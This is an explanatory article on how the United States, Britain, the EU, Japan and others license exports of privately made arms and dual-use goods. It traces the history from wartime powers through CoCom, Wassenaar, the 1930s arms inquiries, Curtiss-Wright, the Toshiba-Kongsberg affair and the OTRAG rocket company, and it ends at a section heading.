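# How democracies have restricted exports of privately made military and dual-use technology

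## What an export restriction is and where the laws came from

An export restriction, or export control, is a legal rule that forbids sending an item, software or knowledge to some or all foreign recipients without the government's permission. Democratic governments apply these rules to weapons and to many civilian products that armies can use, such as machine tools, computer chips and thermal cameras. Private companies fund, develop and make most of these products, but they need permission to sell them to certain foreigners. The United States, Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union all have permanent export control systems, and they negotiate much of the content of their rules together.

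*Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) identifies three practical aims of US export restrictions. The most common is to keep a product from a foreign buyer. Sometimes officials mainly want to keep their own firms out of a trade. In 1974, for example, the United States restricted sales of voice-print analysers to governments that imprisoned dissidents, although those governments could probably buy them elsewhere. And sometimes a government accepts an economic loss to signal disapproval. A restriction with either of the last two aims can succeed even if the buyer gets the product from another country.

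### The basic terms

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export or class of exports, such as a shipment of forty thermal cameras to one named fire brigade in Brazil. Officials decide what needs a licence mainly by using a control list, a published list that usually describes items by their technical characteristics rather than the names used to sell them. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) notes that the EU's list had an entry for imaging cameras with a particular kind of heat-sensing array, whose elements respond to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, but no entry for "infrared cameras".

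Most systems have two such lists. The munitions list covers items designed for military use, such as tank turrets, and the dual-use list covers items with both civilian and military uses, such as thermal cameras that firefighters or infantry could use. In the United States, the State Department runs the munitions list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

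The border between the two lists is partly a matter of policy. The Obama administration moved parts and components that it judged less sensitive from the munitions list to the Commerce list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while BIS processed 55 per cent more licences. The move also loosened the re-export rules for these parts. A foreign product that contains even one ITAR component, of any value, needs State Department approval before its owner may send it to another country. For most dual-use components, US rules apply to the foreign product only when controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations.

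The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, so an engineer who emails a controlled design to a customer in Seoul has exported it. The same provision covers the deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian colleague there, US law treats the explanation as an export to India, and the employer needs a licence if sending the same information to India would need one. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of its total, and about 44 per cent of them concerned Chinese nationals. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, explains that the EAR use a person's most recent citizenship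 or permanent residency to determine nationality, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held.

Other rules depend on the recipient. An end-use control applies because of what the recipient will do with the item. For example, an ordinary chemical pump needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will go into a nerve-agent plant. An end-user control applies because of who the recipient is. The best-known American example is the Entity List, which names companies, research institutes and individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997. A supplier may need a licence to send a listed company something that it could ship without one to an unlisted company nearby.

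A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that they are for a forbidden military or weapons use. It could cover an unlisted steel valve bound for a missile factory, for example. BIS can also privately notify one company, in an is-informed letter, that a specified product or transaction now needs a licence. The letter might say that the company can no longer send one of its processors to a particular country without permission. The published list does not change, and a competitor that has received no letter may not need a licence.

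### One licence application

Suppose a US manufacturer of thermal cameras receives an order from abroad. The company must first classify the camera by comparing its specifications with the entries on the Commerce list and finding the matching classification number (3A001, for example, covers certain semiconductors). If the company is unsure of the classification, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which must answer within 14 calendar days. If it is unsure whether the camera is a military item, it asks the State Department to rule on which department has jurisdiction.

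Evans regards matching a product to the text of the list as interpretation, which the company, the licensing officer and the customs official each do in turn. The wording of the list affects all three. Broad entries make it easy to see where a product falls but lead to more licence applications. Detailed entries spare many exporters from applying, but they need constant revision and give a company more room to argue that its product lies just outside them.

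Next the manufacturer checks the destination and the buyer. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and the country of destination determines whether those reasons make a licence necessary. The company also checks whether the buyer is on the Entity List and considers what it knows about the intended use. An exception to a licence requirement may apply. For example, the Strategic Trade Authorization allows many listed items to go to low-risk countries without an individual licence if the buyer accepts the conditions in writing.

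If the company finds no exception, it applies for a license. BIS has nine days to make a first decision or refer the application to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may all review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give legal grounds for a denial. If it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President.

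The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* sets a limit of 90 calendar days for resolving an application or referring it to the President. A company can wait longer because time spent on certain steps, such as a request for more information, does not count toward the 90 days, and the President has no deadline.

American officials can approve a license application, approve it with conditions such as a ban on resale, or deny it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.6 Denial of license applications* requires officials who intend to deny an application to write to the applicant within five days of the decision. They must give the legal basis, as much detail about the specific considerations as national security allows, and any changes that would lead them to reconsider. The applicant can appeal, including on the ground of foreign availability,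 which means that a supplier outside the United States offers a comparable item in sufficient quantity. Officials may in some cases reverse a denial on that ground. After an approval, they may visit the buyer to check whether the goods arrived and stayed there. Exporters face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation.

Military items face stricter rules. Nearly everything on the munitions list needs a licence for nearly every destination. Any firm that makes such an item must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. The administration must also notify Congress of the largest sales, usually 30 days before it issues the licence, and Congress can block a sale only by passing legislation.

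### From wartime powers to permanent statutes

For a long time, governments restricted trade in military goods only during war. Evans traces the idea to Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who divided goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace, which are now called dual-use. A country at war could seize goods in the first class as contraband, but its right to seize goods in the third depended on the state of the war. The 1909 Declaration of London turned these classes into three agreed lists. It collapsed within a few years because each state could move goods to a stricter list on its own authority, and nearly all trade became contraband during the First World War.

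The American statutes also began in war. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the President cut off trade with enemy countries and their nationals. Congress added peacetime arms licensing in 1935. In July 1940, with Europe at war, it authorised the President to prohibit the export of military equipment and the machinery, tools and materials needed to make it. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) notes that the President had only to determine that the step was necessary for national defence and issue a proclamation describing the goods. In 1942 Congress extended the power to any articles, supplies or technical data.

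Congress kept these powers after the war because foreign demand for American goods was enormous and it feared inflation and shortages at home. Then relations with the Soviet Union broke down, and the Export Control Act of 1949 created the country's first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls. Its stated purposes were to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. Wallerstein and Snyder highlight two features that remained through every later revision they studied: the executive had wide freedom to choose what to restrict, and its rule-making was largely exempt from public comment and almost immune from court review.

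Congress loosened the system in 1969, when it first told officials to consider whether foreign suppliers offered the same goods, and rewrote it in 1979. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 became the separate basis for controls on military items, and the ITAR still rest on it. Congress repeatedly let the dual-use statute expire, and each time the President declared a national emergency and kept the rules in force under emergency economic powers. Apart from a ten-month renewal in 2000 and 2001, the dual-use system relied on those powers from 1994 until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave it a statute with no expiry date. The Act dropped the old aim of preventing domestic shortages and required the President to set up a process for finding "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need new controls.

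Britain kept its wartime law even longer. The Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act of 1939 let ministers restrict goods by order, without scrutiny by Parliament, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* (Aoi, 2016), a survey by an export-control adviser at the Japanese trading house Mitsui. The Act still governed exports in the 1980s, when British firms such as Matrix Churchill sold arms and dual-use goods to Iraq with the government's endorsement. The scandal led to an inquiry under Lord Justice Scott, who reported in 1996 that the Act gave no indication of what the controls were for. Parliament replaced the Act's export provisions with the Export Control Act 2002, which took effect in 2004. France also ran its arms controls under a decree-law of April 1939 until the mid-2000s.

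Japan still bases its export controls on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Act of 1949, which has since been amended.

The European Union came late to export controls, adopting a common regulation for dual-use items in 1994. Its members needed one because, once goods could move freely among them, a sensitive product could leave through whichever country had the weakest rules. They replaced the regulation in 2000, in 2009 and again with Regulation 2021/821, the present law. An EU regulation binds companies directly, but national authorities issue the licences and prosecute offenders. Aoi counted 28 different systems in practice in 2016, and described cases in which one member refused an export and another later licensed the same product for the same customer. Member states still decide on arms exports themselves, within an agreed set of criteria.

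### CoCom, Wassenaar and the law that binds a company

If a country restricts an export on its own, a neighbour's firms may make the sale instead. By 1949 the United States, Britain and France were worried about what the Soviet Union was buying in the West, and the British and French took the lead in persuading other European governments to agree on a common list of restricted goods. This led to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Many histories date it to 1949, but its day-to-day work began in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most of the NATO countries.

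CoCom had no founding treaty and no means of enforcement. Its members kept its existence secret until 1953 and never published its lists, partly because several European governments could not have defended open membership at home. Any member could block a decision. The National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) describes three lists, for munitions, atomic items and industrial goods, and the criteria members adopted in 1978 for deciding which items were strategic. An item could qualify if it was equipment specifically designed for military use, if it was unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, or if the target countries had a shortage of it that they could not make up in time during a war.

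For the most advanced goods, a member that wanted to sell to a Communist country had to ask all the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. The United States applied for more exceptions than any other member and also cast the most vetoes. The members also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. The United States often wanted to slow the Soviet economy in general, and cut its own exports to Eastern Europe from $350 million a year in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952. The Europeans, who depended more on that trade, preferred to restrict only goods with a clear military use, and their view prevailed for most of CoCom's existence.

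After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members closed it on 31 March 1994. Two years later a larger group, including Russia, began the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps agreed lists of conventional arms and dual-use items. People often call it CoCom's successor, but Casey accepts the label only in the sense that it came afterwards. Wassenaar has no target countries and, according to its founding documents, is not intended to impede genuine civilian trade. No member can veto another's export, and a government that wants to approve a sale another member has refused need only consult that member. Wassenaar works alongside three specialised regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987.

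None of these regimes legally binds companies or even its own member states. A Dutch firm that ships a listed machine without a licence breaks EU and Dutch law, but not the Wassenaar Arrangement, since only governments belong to it. Each government copies the agreed lists into its own law, usually almost word for word, and it is generally understood that a government may add items but not remove them. The United States added items from the beginning, restricting many goods that CoCom did not, especially those that only American firms could supply.

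Versions of the Wassenaar list also differ in small ways. Evans reports that Wassenaar members added a note exempting model aircraft from the entry on drones, because the Russian translation of the entry would have covered them. The EU left the note out of its version.

### The maker's place in the rules

These laws depend on the item, its destination and its recipient, and seldom on who made it. The clearest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US dual-use rules. With limited exceptions, the rules apply to every item in the United States, including foreign goods in transit, and to every item of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover products that are on no control list, which are labelled EAR99, though most of these can be exported without a licence. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the maker is private or state-owned, or on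 whether public money paid for the development. A separate rule extends the system to some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

Most of the exceptions are for openly shared information or for items that another agency regulates. The EAR does not apply to published information, for example, or to the results of fundamental research, whether a university or a company produced them.

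According to Evans, the lists do not name particular companies' products because officials would have to keep updating them, and a firm could avoid the restrictions by renaming what it sells.

Export rules do consider the maker in a few ways. An entry for equipment "specially designed for military use" makes the designer's intent relevant, so a product that began as a civilian project may fall on the less restrictive list. An is-informed letter is addressed to a specific firm. Since 2018, US officials have also had to consider how a proposed export would affect the country's own defence industry. None of these provisions exempts a company because it developed the product with its own money.

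## Why private arms makers were licensed rather than nationalised

A product is privately made in the full sense when a private company designed it, paid for its development, manufactured it and still owns it. In practice, different parties often fill these four roles.

In the simple case, a thermal-camera maker designs and builds a new camera itself, its shareholders pay for the work, and no government has any claim on the design. If officials then refuse an export licence, the company keeps the camera and the patents but loses the foreign sales it was counting on to recover its costs.

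Bethlehem Shipbuilding built the cruiser Northampton for the US Navy and made a profit of 25.4 per cent, according to the U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936). The Navy paid for the ship and owned it, so Bethlehem could not have sold it to Argentina, and the Navy needed no export law to stop such a sale. An export restriction would matter only if Bethlehem kept the right to use the plans and wanted to build a second ship for a foreign navy.

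Many weapons fall between these two cases because companies develop them partly with their own money and partly with military help. A state can also hold the shares of a firm that otherwise competes for orders like any other business, as Norway did with the arms maker Kongsberg. "Privately made" therefore fits best when a privately owned company designed and manufactured the product, mainly at its own expense, and would be free to sell it if there were no export law.

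American export law covers both the camera and the second cruiser. If the government refuses an export licence, the camera maker may lose its own investment, while the shipbuilder loses an extra sale of a ship the Navy has already paid it to develop.

### The case for a state monopoly

After the First World War, many people wanted governments to abolish private arms makers. In Article 8 of the League of Nations' founding Covenant of 1919, the members agreed that private manufacture of arms was open to grave objections. The League's Council was to advise on preventing the harm, taking into account the needs of members that could not make their own weapons. A League commission later listed the objections, including that arms firms stirred up war scares, but it recommended neither abolition nor any particular control.

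In February 1935 the British government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, under the former judge Sir John Bankes. According to its terms of reference, reproduced in the National Archives' *Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms*, the commission had to consider whether Britain, alone or with other countries, should prohibit private manufacture and trade in arms and create a state monopoly. It also had to look for ways to meet the objections in Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant, and to review Britain's export licensing.

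Supporters of a state monopoly made the moral argument that nobody should profit from war. They also argued that arms firms had a reason to spread alarm, bribe officials and obstruct disarmament, because they sold more when countries feared each other. The Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker, who had given evidence to the Commission, later told the House of Commons that only governments bought arms and that competition among the makers had largely disappeared, so the industry was already a public service in every respect except ownership (Hansard, May 1937).

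Christopher Addison, a wartime Minister of Munitions, made a military case for a state monopoly. According to *Arms Inquiry*, a Papers Past newspaper report of his evidence, he told the Commission that until May 1915 only the state arsenal at Woolwich had delivered supplies as promised, and that private firms had fallen so far behind that the army narrowly escaped defeat. David Lloyd George, his predecessor in the office, also called for a monopoly. *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a history of the inquiry by Arming All Sides, a project critical of the arms trade, describes another witness, McKinnon Wood, who had spent twenty years in military aviation research and was convinced that private manufacturers sold their designs to foreign governments.

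### Why the Royal Commission chose control

In its unanimous report of autumn 1936, the Commission concluded that replacing Britain's private arms industry with a state monopoly "may be practicable; but it is undesirable".

Britain licensed private arms makers rather than nationalising them mainly to preserve wartime capacity. A country at war needs far more guns, shells and aircraft than in peacetime, so it has to keep spare machinery and trained workers available between wars. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) explains that foreign governments' orders kept specialised plant in use when British forces were buying little, and that civilian factories could switch to war work, as motor-engine factories were then doing with aeroplane engines. To bring all of this under state ownership, the government would have had to nationalise a good deal of ordinary engineering as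 well.

Exports became part of the case for private manufacture. A government that relies on foreign customers to keep its arms factories open will not want to ban foreign sales outright. Licensing lets it permit most sales and stop the ones it considers dangerous.

Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, presented the government departments' views to the Commission and told it that prohibition would be disastrous for imperial defence. Arming All Sides attributes the Commission's verdict on nationalisation partly to his influence, and adds that he later drafted the government's reply to its report.

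The Commission was not persuaded that British firms had stirred up war scares or tried to bribe officials at home. These findings carry limited weight, because its members acknowledged that they had not investigated the alleged abuses in detail. Two of them spent a few hours with the files of one company, Vickers-Armstrongs. According to Noel-Baker, they found a plan to offer £50,000 to the head of a foreign state in return for arms orders. Nobody paid the bribe, but the Commission censured the firms involved. The plan dated from 1930 or 1931, when British arms exports already needed licences, and the Commission remarked that, as a way to prevent abuses, the licensing system "might well not exist".

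So the Commission rejected nationalisation but asked for much stricter control. It wanted the government to take responsibility for the whole industry, under a minister with power over supply for all three armed services. State factories would make every type of weapon, partly as a check on private prices. The government would limit profits in peacetime and abolish them in war. The Commission wanted every application for an export licence to include a certificate from the foreign government receiving the arms. It also wanted to end the private trade in surplus weapons and the "open general licences" that let exporters ship some kinds of arms without applying each time.

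The government accepted the advice against nationalisation but rejected most of the other recommendations. It refused to create a supply ministry, adopt a new scheme for controlling profits or end the surplus trade, according to Papers Past's *No State Monopoly*, a press report on the White Paper of May 1937. Ministers did withdraw open general licences for military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances, a list that the Liberal MP Kingsley Griffith mocked in the Commons.

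Griffith also objected that the Commission had rejected a state monopoly because it had an alternative to offer, and that by refusing the alternative, the government had made the monopoly a political option again. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, answered that some countries would always need to buy arms and, if Britain withdrew, would go to suppliers with weaker controls or none. Exporters still use this argument against restrictions, now calling it foreign availability. Inskip's version depended on his claim that Britain licensed arms more strictly than any other country. The Liberal leader, Sir Archibald Sinclair, agreed that the British system was the best available but thought it still needed the Commission's improvements.

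Britain created a Ministry of Supply in 1939, a few months before the war. France had gone further in 1936 by giving its government the power to nationalise arms firms, although The Spectator (1936) observed that October that the government had made little use of that power.

### The Nye Committee and the 1935 law

American senators came closer to recommending a state monopoly. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a special committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota held 93 hearings between September 1934 and February 1936 and questioned more than 200 witnesses. The committee obtained company correspondence on a scale the British inquiry never attempted, and found much more.

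The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) concluded that almost every American munitions company the committee investigated had at times won foreign business by what amounted to bribery. Some had fought arms embargoes or looked for ways around them. The committee did not find that arms makers alone had caused any war.

The Nye Committee also found that the War Department was helping these companies to sell abroad. Officers wanted the firms to survive until the next war and considered this more important than keeping American designs secret. One general said it was vastly more important to keep the chemical company du Pont making military propellants than to protect the secrets of their manufacture. The British Commission had used the same reasoning about foreign orders to defend private industry, but the Nye Committee saw it as a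 defect because the United States was giving away its military advantages to keep its suppliers solvent.

All seven senators wanted at least strict regulation. Four of them, including Nye, recommended that the government own enough plant to build all its warships and to make its own gun forgings, projectiles and armour plate, as well as the Army's powder, rifles, pistols and machine guns. Much of this would have extended existing practice, since the Army already made its own rifles and field artillery and the Navy built about half its own ships. The four believed that companies could easily evade regulation, for example by inflating their overheads to get round a limit on profits. They also argued that effective control over a company's foreign dealings would amount to control of its management, which they thought impossible under private ownership.

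The other three senators expected government factories to create pressures of their own, because local politicians would demand full production whether or not the country needed the weapons. They thought each weapon would cost more if the factories ran below capacity. They also thought that if private companies stopped making arms, the country would have no reserve of experienced manufacturers when war came.

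The senators in the majority, who favoured government ownership, had some evidence on cost. Studies suggested that Navy yards had built cruisers for about $2.1 million less than private yards in 1927, and that Carnegie Steel had made profits of 42 to 58 per cent on three armour contracts in the early 1930s. But the steel companies said their prices included the cost of idle plant between orders, which a government factory would face too. The majority still expected private companies to do much of the work in a major war, and proposed to keep the state plants small and store tools and dies that private factories could install in wartime. They also left the aircraft industry in private hands, because aeroplanes and engines were still changing quickly, whereas shells and armour plate were more standard products.

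Congress did not adopt the ownership plan. On 31 August 1935, while the committee was still at work, Congress had already passed a licensing law, the *Joint Resolution* (1935). The law required anyone in the business of manufacturing, exporting or importing arms to register with the Secretary of State, list the arms they handled and pay $500 for a certificate that lasted five years. Manufacturers had to register even if they sold nothing abroad. Federal agencies could not buy arms from an unregistered company, which gave domestic suppliers a strong reason to comply. Firms that wanted to export also needed a licence.

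The President decided by proclamation which articles counted as arms, so officials did not have to decide which companies counted as arms companies. Classifying companies would have been difficult because General Electric, Westinghouse and General Motors were among the largest suppliers to the American forces, but most of their products were civilian. The British government had told a League inquiry that no private company in the country was chiefly or largely engaged in making arms, but Vickers-Armstrongs later told the Royal Commission that armament work made up 68.9 per cent of its business.

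A licence was much easier to obtain in 1935 than it is now, because the government had to issue one to any registered company unless the export would break a law or a treaty. Today the State Department can also refuse for reasons of foreign policy or national security. The main restriction in the 1935 law was an embargo that applied to both sides in a foreign war once the President had proclaimed that the war existed. The law was temporary, but *The United States Neutrality Act of 1937* (Garner, 1937) records that Congress made its essential provisions permanent two years later.

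### Fifteen machine guns for Bolivia

By then the Supreme Court had ruled on an earlier and narrower ban. In May 1934 Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco, a region both claimed. Congress authorized the President to prohibit arms sales to the two countries if he had consulted other governments in the Americas and found that a ban might help restore peace. Franklin Roosevelt issued the prohibition the same day. In January 1936 federal prosecutors obtained an indictment against the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation and several others for conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia.

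The defendants mainly argued that Congress, which alone has the power to make federal law, had handed this power to the President. The resolution let him decide whether a ban would help the cause of peace, whether to impose one, when to end it and what exceptions to allow, and it gave him no standard for those choices. The trial court agreed and threw out the charge. The defendants did not claim that owning the guns gave them a right to sell them.

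The government appealed directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which ruled in its favour in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* in December 1936, with one justice dissenting and another taking no part. Justice George Sutherland's opinion left open whether such a loose grant of power would be lawful in a purely domestic matter. In foreign affairs, he wrote, Congress could give the President much more discretion, because the President had diplomats and confidential sources and might have to act on information that he could not publish. Sutherland added that Congress had let presidents impose and lift embargoes at their own discretion since 1794, and that a ruling for the company would have cast doubt on a long series of statutes.

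Roosevelt had revoked the ban in November 1935, and the defendants argued that this ended their liability. The Court disagreed, because the alleged offence took place while the ban was in force.

Roosevelt had acted under a resolution of Congress, so the Court did not need to decide what he could have done without one. Sutherland nevertheless went much further, maintaining that the power to conduct foreign relations had passed directly from the British Crown to the Union and did not depend on the Constitution's specific grants. He also described the President as the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, with a power that did not require an act of Congress.

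Justice Robert Jackson pointed this out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills on his own authority. Jackson regarded much of Sutherland's opinion in *Curtiss-Wright* as dictum, or comment that was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. Historians have criticised the opinion too. The "sole organ" phrase comes from John Marshall's 1800 speech defending President Adams for carrying out a treaty, and Marshall was not claiming that a president could make policy alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as supporting unbounded presidential power and stressed that Congress keeps its authority to make law in foreign affairs.

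Courts still accept the narrower holding that Congress may let the President decide, under very general criteria, which weapons a company can sell and to whom. They also still give officials wide latitude over individual export decisions.

### Government sales and commercial sales

Under current American law, a company's weapons can reach a foreign government by two main routes. In Foreign Military Sales, the US government sells the weapons itself under an agreement with the buyer. The Defense Department either supplies them from its own stocks or buys them from the manufacturer. In a direct commercial sale, the company negotiates its own contract with the foreign buyer and must get a State Department licence before it ships anything.

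Suppose Poland wants to buy a radar that an American firm developed with its own money. In a government sale, the firm has a contract with the Pentagon, and Poland deals with American officials about price, delivery and support. Those officials can decline to offer the radar. In a commercial sale, the State Department can refuse the licence even after the firm and the Polish defence ministry have agreed on everything. Officials also reserve some sensitive weapons for government sale, so their makers cannot use the commercial route even if they paid for the development themselves.

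The ITAR retains the 1935 registration requirement, which applies even to a factory that sells only to the Pentagon, so officials know of most firms that could export arms before any of them applies for a licence. Registration does not give a company permission to export. The dual-use rules do not generally require manufacturers to register, so the Commerce Department may first hear of a maker of machine tools or cameras when the company applies for a licence.

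### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The four senators who favoured government ownership in 1936 believed that a state could not properly control a private arms company's foreign dealings. In a Cold War scandal, a private firm and a state-owned one took part in the same forbidden sale, which offers a rough test of whether government ownership solves the problem.

In 1983 and 1984, two companies secretly sold the Soviet Union special milling machinery and the computer equipment to run it (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, supplied the milling machines, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The sale broke CoCom's rules on exports to the Soviet bloc. American officials blamed it for quieter propellers on Soviet submarines, which, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* explains,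 made the boats harder for NATO to track.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* estimates that this cost the company more than $100 million, or about 12 per cent of its exports. Police raided the company's offices, and the Prime Minister accused it of betraying Japan. The government also changed its general rules, and a US statement of September 1987 welcomed the heavier criminal penalties, stricter licensing and closer monitoring of companies' internal export procedures (Reagan Library 1987).

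Norway could act as Kongsberg's owner as well as its regulator. Its police seized lorry-loads of documents, and the government closed the company's Moscow office and wound up the trading subsidiary involved. The Spectator (1987) suggested that these measures might put the whole company out of business. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to President Reagan to apologise, and her government prepared a comprehensive new export control law. Kongsberg's *Our History* records that the state also split the company into divisions in 1987 and sold several of them, but the timing alone does not show that the scandal caused this.

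A seven-month Norwegian investigation found that Kongsberg's sales with Toshiba Machine were only part of the trade. It had sold most of its control units to companies elsewhere in Europe, which attached them to their own milling equipment and re-exported them to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The investigators named suspected violators in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, as well as Toshiba Machine.

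State ownership did not keep Kongsberg within the rules, although it gave Norway some quick remedies afterwards. A government that owns an exporting arms firm therefore still needs export controls. The case is only limited evidence against the four senators' plan, because they had proposed government plants to supply the American forces, whereas Kongsberg competed for foreign orders and had much the same reasons to sell as a private company.

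Members of the US Congress wanted to punish both companies, but they directed most of their anger at Toshiba, a household name with a large American market. One member smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and some proposals would have banned Toshiba's televisions, computers and other electronic goods from the United States for two to five years. Norway published its investigation partly to try to prevent such measures against Kongsberg, and a Japanese minister flew to Washington to plead for Toshiba.

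The law Congress finally passed, as part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, was milder and treated the two companies alike. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, though Toshiba itself could still sell televisions to American consumers. It also barred federal agencies from buying from either of them or their parent companies, with exceptions for some defence needs and existing contracts.

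## Missiles, rockets and satellites

The milling machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union could shape propellers for merchant ships as well as submarines. Governments must still decide whether such a product belongs on the munitions list, the dual-use list or neither. Officials can classify it by what the designer intended or by what it can do, or a legislature can assign it to a list by law. Governments have used all three approaches for rockets and satellites, sometimes for the same product within a few years.

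### What makes an item military in law

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the 1987 agreement on missile exports, uses several phrases to link a part to a missile. The MTCR (2017) handbook, which the US government produces to help officials apply the rules, explains these phrases. A part is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A part "designed or modified" for a missile can have other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump built for rocket propellant that a chemical plant could use for other corrosive liquids. The broadest phrase, "usable in", covers anything that would work in a missile, even if nobody designed it for one.

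The wording of a control list can decide whether a civilian manufacturer needs an export licence. For example, a company might make a refinery valve that would also work in a rocket engine. It would need a licence to export the valve if the list covers valves "usable in" rockets, but not if the list covers only valves "specially designed" for them.

An item can have an obvious military use and still be listed as dual-use. In the late 1980s, members of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, asked about a naval navigation system called the PL-41/Mk 3. *Der Spiegel* had reported that, on a warship, it calculated firing angles for rockets, guns and torpedoes. The government replied that exporting it required a licence, but under a dual-use entry. In its view, special design features made equipment military.

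### Why a space rocket is hard to tell from a missile

A satellite launcher and a ballistic missile both consist of engines, a guidance system, a body and a payload. According to the MTCR handbook, the critical differences are the payload and the intended use. A launcher can serve as a missile if it is given a weapon and different guidance software. Unlike a satellite, a long-range warhead needs a re-entry vehicle to protect it as it comes back through the atmosphere, but most of the difficult engineering is the same.

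The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003, explains that China's DF-5A intercontinental missile also served as the booster for several of the Long March rockets that launched satellites. This made it hard for outsiders to count China's missiles, because a booster built for a satellite launch could add to the number available for deployment.

A private rocket company can't prove its peaceful intentions by letting inspectors examine its rocket, because a rocket built to launch satellites is much the same machine as a missile.

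### OTRAG in Zaire and Libya

OTRAG, short for Orbital Transport und Raketen AG, was a private West German company that wanted to launch satellites cheaply. In 1975 its founder, Lutz Kayser, chose a test site in Shaba, a province of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to CongoForum's *1975 OTRAG*, the rocket engineers Kurt Debus and Wernher von Braun opposed the choice because they worried Zaire might acquire missile technology from the site. Kayser went ahead anyway, and testing began in 1977.

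The American journalist Tad Szulc alleged that OTRAG was a front for the West German government, which he said was secretly testing cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in breach of the 1954 limits on its rearmament. Reason's *African Deception* (1978) quotes his charges. The CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978), a covering note dated 2 May, shows that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had requested an intelligence assessment only days earlier. Hansard (1978) records that a British minister told the House of Lords that November that OTRAG was a private company and a matter for West Germany and Zaire.

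Until then, Bonn had little legal power over OTRAG's exports. Its export list included rockets, but in the weapons section, so a company needed a licence only if its rocket was suitable for military use. An exporter could say that its product was a civilian satellite launcher and ship it without applying for a licence.

The government closed this gap on 3 May 1978. The Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Sechsunddreißigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Ausfuhrliste* (1978), an order amending the export list, added an entry for all other rockets and their specially designed parts, whatever their purpose. The entry included rockets fit only for testing and exempted only very small ones, such as fireworks and toys. In explaining the order, the government cited a growing civilian market for launchers and private companies that had recently begun developing rockets. It feared that exporters would cite civilian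 use to ship rockets that could damage West Germany's foreign relations. It did not name OTRAG. But a government secretly using the company as a front would have had little reason to subject its exports to a public licensing rule, so the order counts somewhat against Szulc's story.

The new rule applied to goods leaving West Germany, so it gave Bonn no direct control over equipment already in Africa and did not generally cover the work of German engineers there. Diplomatic pressure seems to have done more to end the project in Zaire. According to CongoForum, France and the Soviet Union pressed Zaire to close the site in 1979, and their leaders then persuaded Bonn to shut down OTRAG's German operations. *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025), an article in *Astropolitics*, also describes resistance from the United States and West Germany.

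OTRAG moved from Zaire to Libya and continued to develop rockets there. The move did not end concerns about missile technology, since Western governments found Libya at least as troubling a host as Zaire.

### The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre line

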